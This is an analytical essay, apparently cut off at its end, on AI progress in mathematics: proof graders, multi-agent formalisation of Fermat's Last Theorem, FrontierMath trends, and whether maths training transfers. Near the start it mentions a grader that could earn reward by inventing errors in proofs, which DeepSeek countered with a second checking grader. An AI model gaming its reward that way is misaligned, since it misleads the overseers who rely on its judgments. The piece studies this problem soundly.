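Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade proofs instead. Without such training, their models often passed proofs with obvious errors. Mathematicians gave sample proofs a score of 0, ½ or 1, and the grader received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. But the grader could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the correct low score while inventing the errors in it, so DeepSeek trained a second grader to check whether the errors the first one listed were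 real.

DeepSeek then used the graders in place of Lean to train the prover. About a quarter of the prover's reward depended on how accurately it assessed its own proof, so it earned more for admitting a mistake than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct. As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the first grader needed more training. DeepSeek graded each new proof many times and kept the verdicts that the second grader confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic verdicts entirely replaced human ones.

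For the hardest contest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 gradings or it had completed 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for American undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Human experts confirmed the marks.

Repetition can make even a poor grader useful. If a grader misses a certain error nine times in ten, the probability that it misses it 64 times in a row is 0.9^64, or about one in 850. But this again assumes that the gradings are independent, and all 64 come from one model. Unlike Lean, a model can miss an error every time if recognizing it is beyond the model's ability. Research mathematics probably contains more errors of that kind than contests do, which may be why OpenAI at first believed its wrong answer to the second First Proof question.

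### Longer reasoning and teams of agents

Besides grading its work, a model can reason for longer before it answers. It writes out its working, tries an approach, notices a mistake and goes back. DeepSeek's model could write up to about 128,000 tokens in one attempt, roughly the length of a novel, and could then reread the attempt and start revising it. Some of this behaviour seems to arise from the training itself. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters without showing it any human solutions. It began to check its own work and pursue several lines of reasoning side by side, presumably because attempts that did so succeeded more often.

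The reasoning that a single model can write out is still too short for the largest proofs. In April 2026 Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were like jumping robots, which could sometimes leap up a six-foot wall but could not plan a route up a mountain. Developers have since had some success with teams of agents that share a plan.

The best-documented case is the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran from 7 to 17 August 2026, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. Formalising a theorem at the research frontier used to take much longer. *Prove2Me* (2026) mentions a result by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze that took volunteers about eighteen months to formalise, and Buzzard had five years of funding to work on formalising Fermat's Last Theorem.

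Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built. It keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so an agent can look up which statements are ready to prove. Each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite one another's work. Because Lean checks the proofs, an agent can safely use another agent's lemma without reading its proof.

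Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. They produced about six billion tokens, which would cost $240,000 at $40 per million, the price Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives for the company's newer model. The agents followed a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told them what to do next, for example to finish a particular theorem soon.

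Anthropic later repeated the exercise without Prove2Me and with no researcher steering the agents (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the earlier run and producing a proof one-seventh as long. But this team had a newer model, and Anthropic helped it by supplying a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved.

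In both runs the agents knew that a proof existed and roughly how it went. The runs therefore show that agents can carry out an enormous plan, but are much weaker evidence that they can make one. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is better evidence that they can, if the company's account is right. Formalising and discovering proofs also overlap. Anthropic finds that Claude often writes pieces of a new proof in Lean to test whether an idea works.

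Mathematics may make teams of AI agents look more capable than they are at other work, because a request to prove a lemma is about as clear as a request can be. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear result. They still struggle when they have to deal with one another as lasting colleagues who have their own goals and no obvious boss.

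### New ability, or better use of an old one?

How far this training can go depends partly on whether it enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it reliable at problems that the base model, the one before reinforcement learning, could already solve occasionally. If it adds only reliability, the gains will stop once the model solves those problems consistently.

Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts at each problem. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that with hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems than the trained one, including nearly everything the trained one can solve. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), which summarises that finding, looks at single attempts instead. It counts a problem as newly solvable if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Few problems meet this standard, even though it may include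 some that the base model would have solved on a ninth attempt. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit and making fewer mistakes.

Other experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model began to get right after training, and found that the base model also solved every one within 64 tries. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work, and that they mainly learn from training when to do so. In one case, starting the base model's answer with a word such as "Alright" produced much of the same gain as training.

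Under other conditions, training adds more to what a model can solve. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning increased the number of problems a model could solve in 32 attempts, unless the model had already studied worked solutions to the practice questions, in which case the number fell slightly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving a model a little help from a teacher on problems slightly too hard for it, until it succeeded at them occasionally and ordinary training could take over. Tang and colleagues found that an early phase of training widened the range of problems their trillion-parameter model could solve, and a much longer phase made it more reliable within that range.

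These findings conflict less than they seem to, because greater reliability at small steps can amount to a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by improving simple skills that the model then combines. If a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole proof about once in 37,000 attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds more than once in three attempts. The base model arguably had the ability already, but it succeeded too rarely to be useful.

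Most of these experiments also used small models and problems for school pupils or undergraduates. Nobody can give a base model enough attempts to find out whether it would ever have proved the Unique Games Conjecture. AlphaProof offers some evidence from harder problems. Its final version solved about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with a short search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly longer searches. It seems likely that reinforcement learning has extended what models can do in practice, and that how far it can do so depends heavily on the quality of the base model.

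### How long the loop can continue

There are good reasons to expect this kind of training to keep working. Practice material is virtually unlimited, because a program can always generate another statement. Lean is as reliable at checking a proof that no person could follow as it is at checking a school exercise, whereas human markers become slower and less reliable as the work gets harder. Each theorem that a system proves can also be used to prove others. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that if enough links connect theorems to one another, a prover and a problem-setter working together can make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. But proving more theorems doesn't necessarily add to knowledge. Anyone can prove endless theorems by adding larger and larger numbers, and Chen and Li worry about problem-setters that produce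 needlessly complicated theorems.

AI has so far improved very fast at mathematics. AlphaProof solved 56 per cent of the problems in the half of PutnamBench it was tested on, with up to 500 chip-days of extra training per problem. PutnamBench is a collection of past Putnam problems in Lean. By September 2026, five systems had reported solving all 672 problems in the collection, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). Models may have seen published solutions to old Putnam problems, but they have also improved on new ones. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, one of them open-source, solved all twelve problems of the 2025 contest.

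Computing power is one limit. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and translating the problems took another 100,000 chip-days. Adding more computing also brings diminishing returns. Raising the extra training from 50 to 500 chip-days per problem increased AlphaProof's score on past Olympiad problems only from 54 to 58 per cent. Better methods can reduce the cost, as they did between the two Fermat runs. Smaller projects are already cheap. For example, Anthropic researchers with three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise the theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

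Problems that offer no partial success are a harder obstacle. Lean gives no credit for a proof with one missing step, so a model that never completes a proof has nothing to learn from. Some mathematical problems do offer partial success, such as searches for the largest or smallest object of some kind, where any improvement in size is a better answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs that carry out these searches. Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 problems, and it improved on the best known answer for 23 of them. A yes-or-no question like the Riemann hypothesis has no such scale. Breaking the problem into lemmas gives a system smaller results to prove, but Lean doesn't measure whether a lemma brings the system closer to proving the theorem.

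Choosing lemmas is a small example of deciding what is worth proving, which no proof checker grades. Hubert and colleagues point out that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research also needs new ones. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, told Quanta Magazine that there are "infinitely many ways to formulate any piece of math". Lean will accept any consistent definition, whether or not it is useful.

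Models can judge such things to some extent, and Bailey and colleagues measured how much this judgement helped. Removing the copy of the model that graded problems for clarity and relevance lowered the estimated share of target problems that the system would eventually solve from about 67 to 65.5 per cent, a drop not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. When the researchers also stopped showing the unsolved targets to the copy that set the problems, the system's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. The system could invent useful practice problems, but people had to supply the goal. People also supplied the goal in the second Fermat run, where Anthropic chose the theorem and provided the milestones and definitions, and the agents decided how to divide the work.

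## Was the improvement a jump or the continuation of a trend?

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians. The benchmark was built for Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. At the time, no model could solve 2 per cent of the problems. Less than two years later, a model solved 98 per cent of the hardest ones. A steady rise in ability would have produced very similar scores, even though the change looks like a jump.

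Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers of problems as running from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score, 6.3 per cent, according to Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13 per cent that autumn. By January 2026 the record was 19 per cent, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports a score of 88 per cent for Anthropic's model in June. The 98 per cent figure comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of the model.

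OpenAI paid for the benchmark and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch uses for scoring, along with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score in January, when it solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

### How steady growth can look like a jump

Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*d*)), where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the problem's difficulty. As *a* − *d* increases from −4 to 4 in steps of two, the chance rises from 2 per cent to 12, 50, 88 and then 98 per cent.

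If each step takes six months, the score rises by 10 points in the first half-year, by 38 in each of the next two, and by 10 in the last. Someone who watched only the middle year would see the score rise from 12 to 88 per cent and might suspect a breakthrough, although ability grew at the same pace throughout.

Inverting the formula gives rough estimates of *a* − *d* from the Tier 4 scores. This treats all the problems as equally hard, which they are not.

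| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Estimated *a* − *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | −2.7 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | −0.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 3.9 |

From July to January the estimate rose by 1.9, or about 0.3 a month. Over the next five months it rose by 2.8, or nearly 0.6 a month. At face value, the pace of progress almost doubled.

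But in between, on 12 June 2026, Epoch released a new version of the problems that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 deleted problems in Tier 4. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so the older scores were probably too low. If no model could have scored on any of those 19 problems, then o4-mini solved 3 of about 30 sound problems and GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, and the pace was 0.37 a month before January and 0.40 after it. That is the extreme case, so the true change in pace was presumably between no acceleration and a doubling.

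The last row of the table adds little evidence because the corrected Tier 4 has only about forty problems. One more mistake by Astra would have lowered the estimate from 3.9 to 3.0.

Tracking a single company's models can also exaggerate the speed of progress. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on Tier 4 in early 2026. Anthropic's score had risen to 88 per cent about half a year later, partly because the company was catching up with OpenAI.

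### Tests that are too easy or too hard

With the same curve, a real acceleration can be hard to see. When *a* − *d* is 5, a model should solve 99.3 per cent of problems, and would get all forty right about three times in four. When it is 8, the model would almost always do so. If a model already solves nearly every problem, its ability could therefore start to grow several times faster and its Tier 4 scores would barely change.

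A test also misses improvement if its problems leave a gap in difficulty. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, two companies' models won gold by solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any AI had solved. The contest therefore only confirmed that the models' ability lay somewhere between "medium" and "brutal" problems.

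Ten months later a model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the Riemann hypothesis followed six months after that. Epoch's verdict was about how much the contest could reveal, so later success doesn't refute it. But Epoch perhaps dismissed the result too easily. Before the contest, it gave only a 5 per cent chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, the two hardest slots. Models then solved problem 3. Epoch discounted this because the problem turned out to be unusually easy for its slot, which is fair, though one can nearly always find such a reason afterwards. Epoch did see one real advance, in reliability, which long proofs need. The models got all five proofs right with only one submission for each and no program to check them.

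In October 2025 Epoch underestimated the models again, partly because of errors in its own answer key. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that models had between them solved 57 per cent of the problems at least once, and estimates that about 20 per cent were out of reach. The estimate assumed that at most 10 per cent of the problems contained errors. The actual figure was 42 per cent, so models may already have solved most of the sound problems.

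Epoch has since built harder tests from unsolved problems, including FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of about 50 whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes the first success, in March 2026, on a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019 and rated "moderately interesting". The set is better for recording milestones than for measuring the pace of progress. Epoch thinks that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so nobody knows the highest possible score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the organisation also changed how it counts solutions that people and AI found together in September.

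The other test is FrontierMath Erdős, which Adamczewski and Burnham (2026) presented on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the main catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked 68 open problems that seemed both difficult and important. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and has to write a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3 per cent) in the same month that OpenAI announced the model's score of 98 per cent on Tier 4. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

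The models that scored zero may be only slightly weaker than Astra, rather than on the other side of a threshold. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving each of the 68 problems would score zero about half the time (0.99^68 ≈ 0.5). The Lean requirement also lowers every score. Adamczewski and Burnham mention that OpenAI's proof about unit distances took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relies on.

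Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that Astra solved two of the problems in all ten attempts at them and three others in some attempts. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems and solved none. When the chances of success are this close to 0 or 1, a small gain in ability can be enough to make a problem that was almost never solved reliably solvable.

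Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August. This looks much more like an acceleration than anything in the Tier 4 scores does, but the 17 solutions did not come from a test with a fixed budget.

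### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on dozens of benchmarks into a single score, using a curve like the one above. The score has no maximum. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gives Astra 166 on the general index and 170 on the mathematics version, both records. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that, as recently as May, Anthropic's models tended to do worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest, though the two newest were within a point. Astra's mathematics record therefore does not mean that every company's models had surged ahead in mathematics.

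The general index did start rising faster, but much earlier. Epoch dates the change to early 2024, according to Todd's spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, outsiders estimated its score at about 161, which was on the faster trend. Astra scored 166 five months later, a gain of about one point a month.

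On Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably includes more programming tasks, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large increase in the computing used for training. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. An increase like that brings forward progress that would have come later, and the company can't repeat a fivefold increase every two months. A single model above the trend is therefore weak evidence that the trend has changed.

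### Money, selection and unreported failures

Unreported failures make it hard to measure both success rates and trends, because a company that tries ten times as many problems will announce more proofs even if its model is no better. Adamczewski and Bloom quote a 2026 lecture in which Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". They also mention a rare case in which the number of attempts is public. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 Erdős problem statements then in one Lean collection, and the agent settled nine, or under 3 per cent.

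Publication dates are similarly misleading. OpenAI released hundreds of results on 6 October, so a graph of results by publication date would show a jump that day even if the company had found them at a steady rate since spring.

The effect of spending is harder to assess, because more money clearly buys some results. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes problem, and no earlier model had comparable resources. On the Erdős problems, however, extra spending brought only modest gains. Epoch spent about $20,000 on Astra's official run, which solved two problems, and over $220,000 on all its attempts together, which solved five.

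The best evidence that the models themselves improved comes from First Proof, which has now run three rounds of unpublished research problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system solved six or seven of ten in June. In October, ProofCouncil, which runs on Astra, solved nine for $1,888, up from seven for $3,200 in the previous round (First Proof, 2026). OpenAI's model on its own went from five to seven while its cost fell from $117 to $36. Since costs fell, more spending per problem can't explain these gains. On the curve above, OpenAI's gain is about 0.2 a month and ProofCouncil's about 0.3, and neither is faster than the pace on Tier 4 in 2025. However, each round has only ten problems, all new, so a difference of two could easily be luck.

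### How fast people and AI make discoveries

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, looked at total output instead. Its note *How much has discovery accelerated?*, dated 14 August 2026, plots public discoveries over time, whether or not AI made them, to check for a change of slope around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but warns that mistakes probably remain.

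The sharpest change was in the number of software flaws disclosed. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 security flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Microsoft was on course for about two and a half times its 2025 total. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew far more slowly. In one data set, it rose by 10 per cent in half a year, while new disclosures rose by 45 per cent. Some of the rise in disclosures may come from people spending more on looking for flaws.

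In mathematics, METR found a likely but smaller acceleration. Monthly preprints in combinatorics roughly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a count of papers doesn't measure discoveries. Lists of open problems are a better guide, but they are short. On a list of 100 kept by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two problems a year had been solved since 2019. Three were solved between January and mid-August 2026, counting one that was only half solved. At the old rate, the chance of three or more in that time would be about one in nine. Solutions to Erdős problems also became more frequent, but their dates are unreliable, and the rate had already risen in 2024 for reasons METR can't explain.

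METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people try to make something faster or smaller. It followed seven long-running efforts, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and the chess engine Stockfish, which has improved by about 50 rating points a year since 2013. AI contributed to the records in two of the seven, but the rate of improvement didn't change in any of them. METR finds this puzzling because researchers reported in January that they had improved on the best known answers to all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. AI companies have also often announced efficiency gains found with their own AI tools. The companies may be keeping other such discoveries secret, since a faster way to train models is very valuable to them.

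METR's note predates the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's October release, and the results on the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. It lists six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open and calls the series of solutions too sparse to use. Fourteen weeks later, AI had solved two of the six and half of a third problem. Mathematicians had solved one in the previous 26 years, and at that rate the chance of two or more being solved in fourteen weeks is about one in 19,000. The rate at which famous problems are solved has clearly jumped. This could happen without a jump in ability if several of the problems were about equally hard for AI and steadily improving models became able to solve them in the same autumn.

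Mathematicians' use of AI also rose quickly. Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, counted acknowledgements of AI in preprints for Epoch. The share of preprints with an acknowledgement rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the increase may come from mathematicians disclosing their use more often, since they began signing the Leiden Declaration in June. Others may still use AI without disclosing it. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes going through a week of new papers in two fields by hand in September, partly to remind authors of their duty to report how they had used AI.

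### Evidence that would separate the two

AI's mathematical ability has probably grown quickly and fairly steadily since 2024, perhaps somewhat faster in 2026, and in the autumn it became strong enough to put many famous problems within reach. In April, Quanta Magazine similarly called the summer of 2025 an inflection point that "didn't come out of nowhere", because Google DeepMind had been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. The evidence does not rule out a real jump inside the companies, because no outsider has tested their strongest models on a fixed set of problems.

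OpenAI could partly answer this question by publishing the number of problems it attempted before October, the date its model solved each one, and the cost of the failed attempts. Testing older models with the same tools and budgets as the new ones would also help. If a model from January could solve many of the October problems with a large enough budget, spending would explain much of the improvement.

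Epoch can use the Erdős set to test this without the companies' cooperation, provided it leaves out any problem whose solution a new model could have seen in training. Astra's 3 per cent corresponds to an *a* − *d* of about −3.5. If ability keeps growing at 0.4 a month and the simple curve holds, the best model in March 2027 should solve about 25 per cent of comparable problems for $300 each. If ability grows twice as fast, that model should solve nearly 80 per cent. If two successive models came close to the higher figure, their results would be hard to explain as a continuation of the trend.

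## Does ability in mathematics carry over to other work?

New models are often better than earlier ones at both mathematics and programming, for at least three possible reasons. A model may learn something from mathematics, such as how to split a problem into cases, that also helps it to program. The company may train it in the same way on both subjects, using a proof checker for mathematics and a set of tests for programming. Or the company may start from a better base model, which would have done better at both anyway.

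All three explanations can be partly true, but each would show up in different evidence. If mathematical skill transfers, a model trained only on mathematics should improve at other work. If the training method transfers, using it on another checkable task should bring similar gains, though somebody has to build the checker and pay for the training. If the gains come from the base model, scores should rise together even in subjects nobody trained the model on. In that case, proving a great theorem would still be a sign of wider ability, but more training on mathematics would do little to widen it.

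### From the Riemann hypothesis to anything testable

In a statement that Mowshowitz reprints, Yudkowsky expects the training methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

This assumes that the methods were general, which they probably were. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May was an ordinary language model with no special training in mathematics, according to the podcast host Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* But the Riemann proof also needed Alpöge, and a company can't increase its supply of mathematicians the way it can increase its computing power.

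Yudkowsky also assumes that the methods work on whatever people can test. The best evidence for this comes from software. Wiblin reports that METR and many others have found that the best predictor of where AI improves fastest is how much feedback a model gets on whether it is succeeding. METR measures software tasks by how long they take a professional. The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate doubled every seven months until mid-2024, and has doubled about every four months since.

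However, a definite test can still be slow. A clinical trial shows whether a drug works, but it takes years, so no model can learn from a million of them. Yudkowsky's claim is most plausible where tests are quick, cheap and hard to cheat. AI research, the case that matters most, has both quick and slow tests. A change to a small model takes hours to test, while a change that only matters in the largest models may take months.

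The comparison with 15 per cent enriched uranium makes the remaining distance look short. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for every atom of the kind used in weapons. At 15 per cent enrichment, fewer than six of those 140 are left, and the same machines can remove them.

An inspector can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is, but AI has no comparable measure of what remains, so we might find out how far it had progressed only afterwards. Each stage of enrichment leaves less material for the next one to process, while AI's later stages could well be harder than its earlier ones. The skills it still lacks are of many kinds, and it lacks some of them because nobody has a good test for them. The comparison works better for skills that do have good tests, since companies can run much the same process on them. Yudkowsky says only that the process may generalise, at a time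 nobody can predict.

Williams replies that the skill may not reach far beyond mathematics and code. In saying so, Williams concedes a lot to Yudkowsky, because AI research relies heavily on both. Williams even remarks that proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable. An AI that could improve AI but was poor at unrelated tasks would be exactly what Yudkowsky fears. The reply is more effective against people who take the proof as a sign that AI can already do most human work.

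### Training a model only on mathematics

To find out whether mathematical skill transfers, researchers train a copy of a small model on mathematics alone and compare it with the original on other tests. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than 20 openly available models that were good at mathematics. In most of them, the gains had not carried over to other subjects. The kind of training seemed to matter most. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved in other subjects too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse.

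Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems, using either imitation or reinforcement learning. Imitation raised the score on a standard set of contest problems from 60 to 85 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88. But imitation lowered the programming score from 30 to 22 per cent and the score for following instructions from 69 to 42. Reinforcement learning raised the programming score to 41 and left the instruction-following score about the same. It also changed the model's internal workings less than imitation did, presumably because the model was learning from its own attempts.

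*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reinforcement learning with the same model and with Google's Gemma. The table gives percentage scores before and after training on mathematics alone.

| Experiment | Contest mathematics | Programming | Planning | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 60.4 → 87.8 | 29.7 → 40.6 | 10.7 → 65.4 | 69.2 → 70.0 |
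| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 75.5 → 87.4 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B | 80.9 → 82.9 | 30.5 → 30.8 | 69.3 → 65.0 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The very large gain in planning in the first row probably overstates how much the model's planning improved. The same untrained Qwen model scored 11 per cent on this test in one experiment and 54 per cent in the other, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran or marked the test. A base model often fails only because it doesn't give its answer in the expected form, and almost any training can fix that.

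Gemma hardly improved at mathematics, so its results are weak evidence on whether mathematical skill transfers. But the same training had opposite side effects on the two models. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 31 to 23 per cent and Gemma's rose from 43 to 53.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by a change in how often a model tries each approach. Suppose that, on a new kind of problem, a model uses approach A 50 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 20 per cent. Training on mathematics rewards A and B but never C. In the limiting case of their theory, the model stops using C and keeps A and B in the same ratio, so A rises to 62.5 per cent and B to 37.5 per cent. The model then does better than before if the new problem needs B, but always fails if it needs C.

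Qwen's answers fit this account fairly well. Over 16 attempts at a question, the untrained model used an average of 3.2 different approaches and the trained model used 2.7. But about one in eight of the trained model's answers used an approach that hadn't appeared in the untrained model's 16 attempts, so training did more than narrow the choice.

Another comparison suggests that much of the apparent transfer has little to do with mathematics. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a smaller Qwen model on 5,000 mathematics problems and another on 5,000 everyday requests. A separate model that had learned what people prefer scored the answers to the everyday requests. On a test of simple programming, the copy trained on mathematics improved from 59 to 83 per cent, and the copy trained on everyday requests reached 82. On contest mathematics, the model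 scored 72 per cent before training, and the copy trained on everyday requests reached 79, compared with 80 for the copy trained on mathematics.

If practice on everyday requests improves mathematics about as much as practice on mathematics does, both are probably helping the model use what it had already learned from text. But training on mathematics improved open-ended conversation less than training on everyday requests did. A judge (another model) preferred the answers of the copy trained on everyday requests to a set of reference answers 61 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the copy trained on mathematics and 4 per cent for the untrained model. Yin and colleagues also tested a model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects. It too scored 30 per cent, so more checkable practice did not make up for the lack of practice on everyday requests.

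Training on mathematics helped little even with logic. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Training on mathematics raised its score from 21 to 30 per cent, while training on such puzzles raised it to 98 per cent. Training on mathematics could also weaken other skills. A model first trained on science questions scored 38 per cent in science, and further training on mathematics cut this to 25 per cent.

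Two other experiments suggest that a model's earlier training matters more than the subject it practises. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to reason coherently through contest mathematics without ordinary pretraining on text, but failed at programming. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models learned from a stronger teacher model. Lessons about code or science improved their mathematics, and the choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of subject.

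Other results are more encouraging for transfer. In *ROSS* (2026), further mathematics training of a 35-billion-parameter model improved every programming and instruction-following score measured. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a model trained to look up what it needed in a mathematics textbook also got better at applying unfamiliar knowledge in other fields, by up to 4.5 percentage points. Models that learned to reason from a fixed set of pages improved less consistently. The paper suggests that proof training rewards valid derivations, while many practical tasks require a model to follow a prescribed procedure and satisfy a lot of detailed constraints.

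Mathematical skill does seem to transfer, but usually by a modest amount, and learning it can weaken other skills. All these models are small, however, and their training was short by the standards of the leading companies. Longer training on harder mathematics could teach more widely useful habits, such as noticing a mistake made many pages earlier, but nobody outside those companies can run that experiment.

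### Mathematics and software at the frontier

Outsiders have to judge the largest models by comparing scores. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The best general score had been rising by about a point a month, so Astra was perhaps three months behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

The best model at mathematics was not the best at software, but it was not far behind. It should have led in both if mathematical skill carried over completely, and it could have been far behind in software if the two skills were unrelated. The scores look like the result of a strong base model that improves both, plus some extra training in whichever subject each company cares about more. Two models are too few to establish this, though, and every company trains on both subjects, so the training method could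 also have raised both scores.

Claude's history supports the idea that a company's priorities matter. In May, when Claude models were still catching up in mathematics, Epoch AI reported that they had consistently done better at software than their general scores would predict. Six months later, Claude worked out most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A model can evidently catch up quickly in a subject that has good tests. Nearly all the benchmarks behind these general scores have clear right answers, so the scores can't show whether AI is improving as fast at work that has none.

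### Weddings, cafés and other messy work

A model has uneven ability when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that seem easier. Williams's wedding is an imaginary example, but researchers have tested some real ones. Wiblin reviewed them on 3 July 2026, before most of the year's major proofs.

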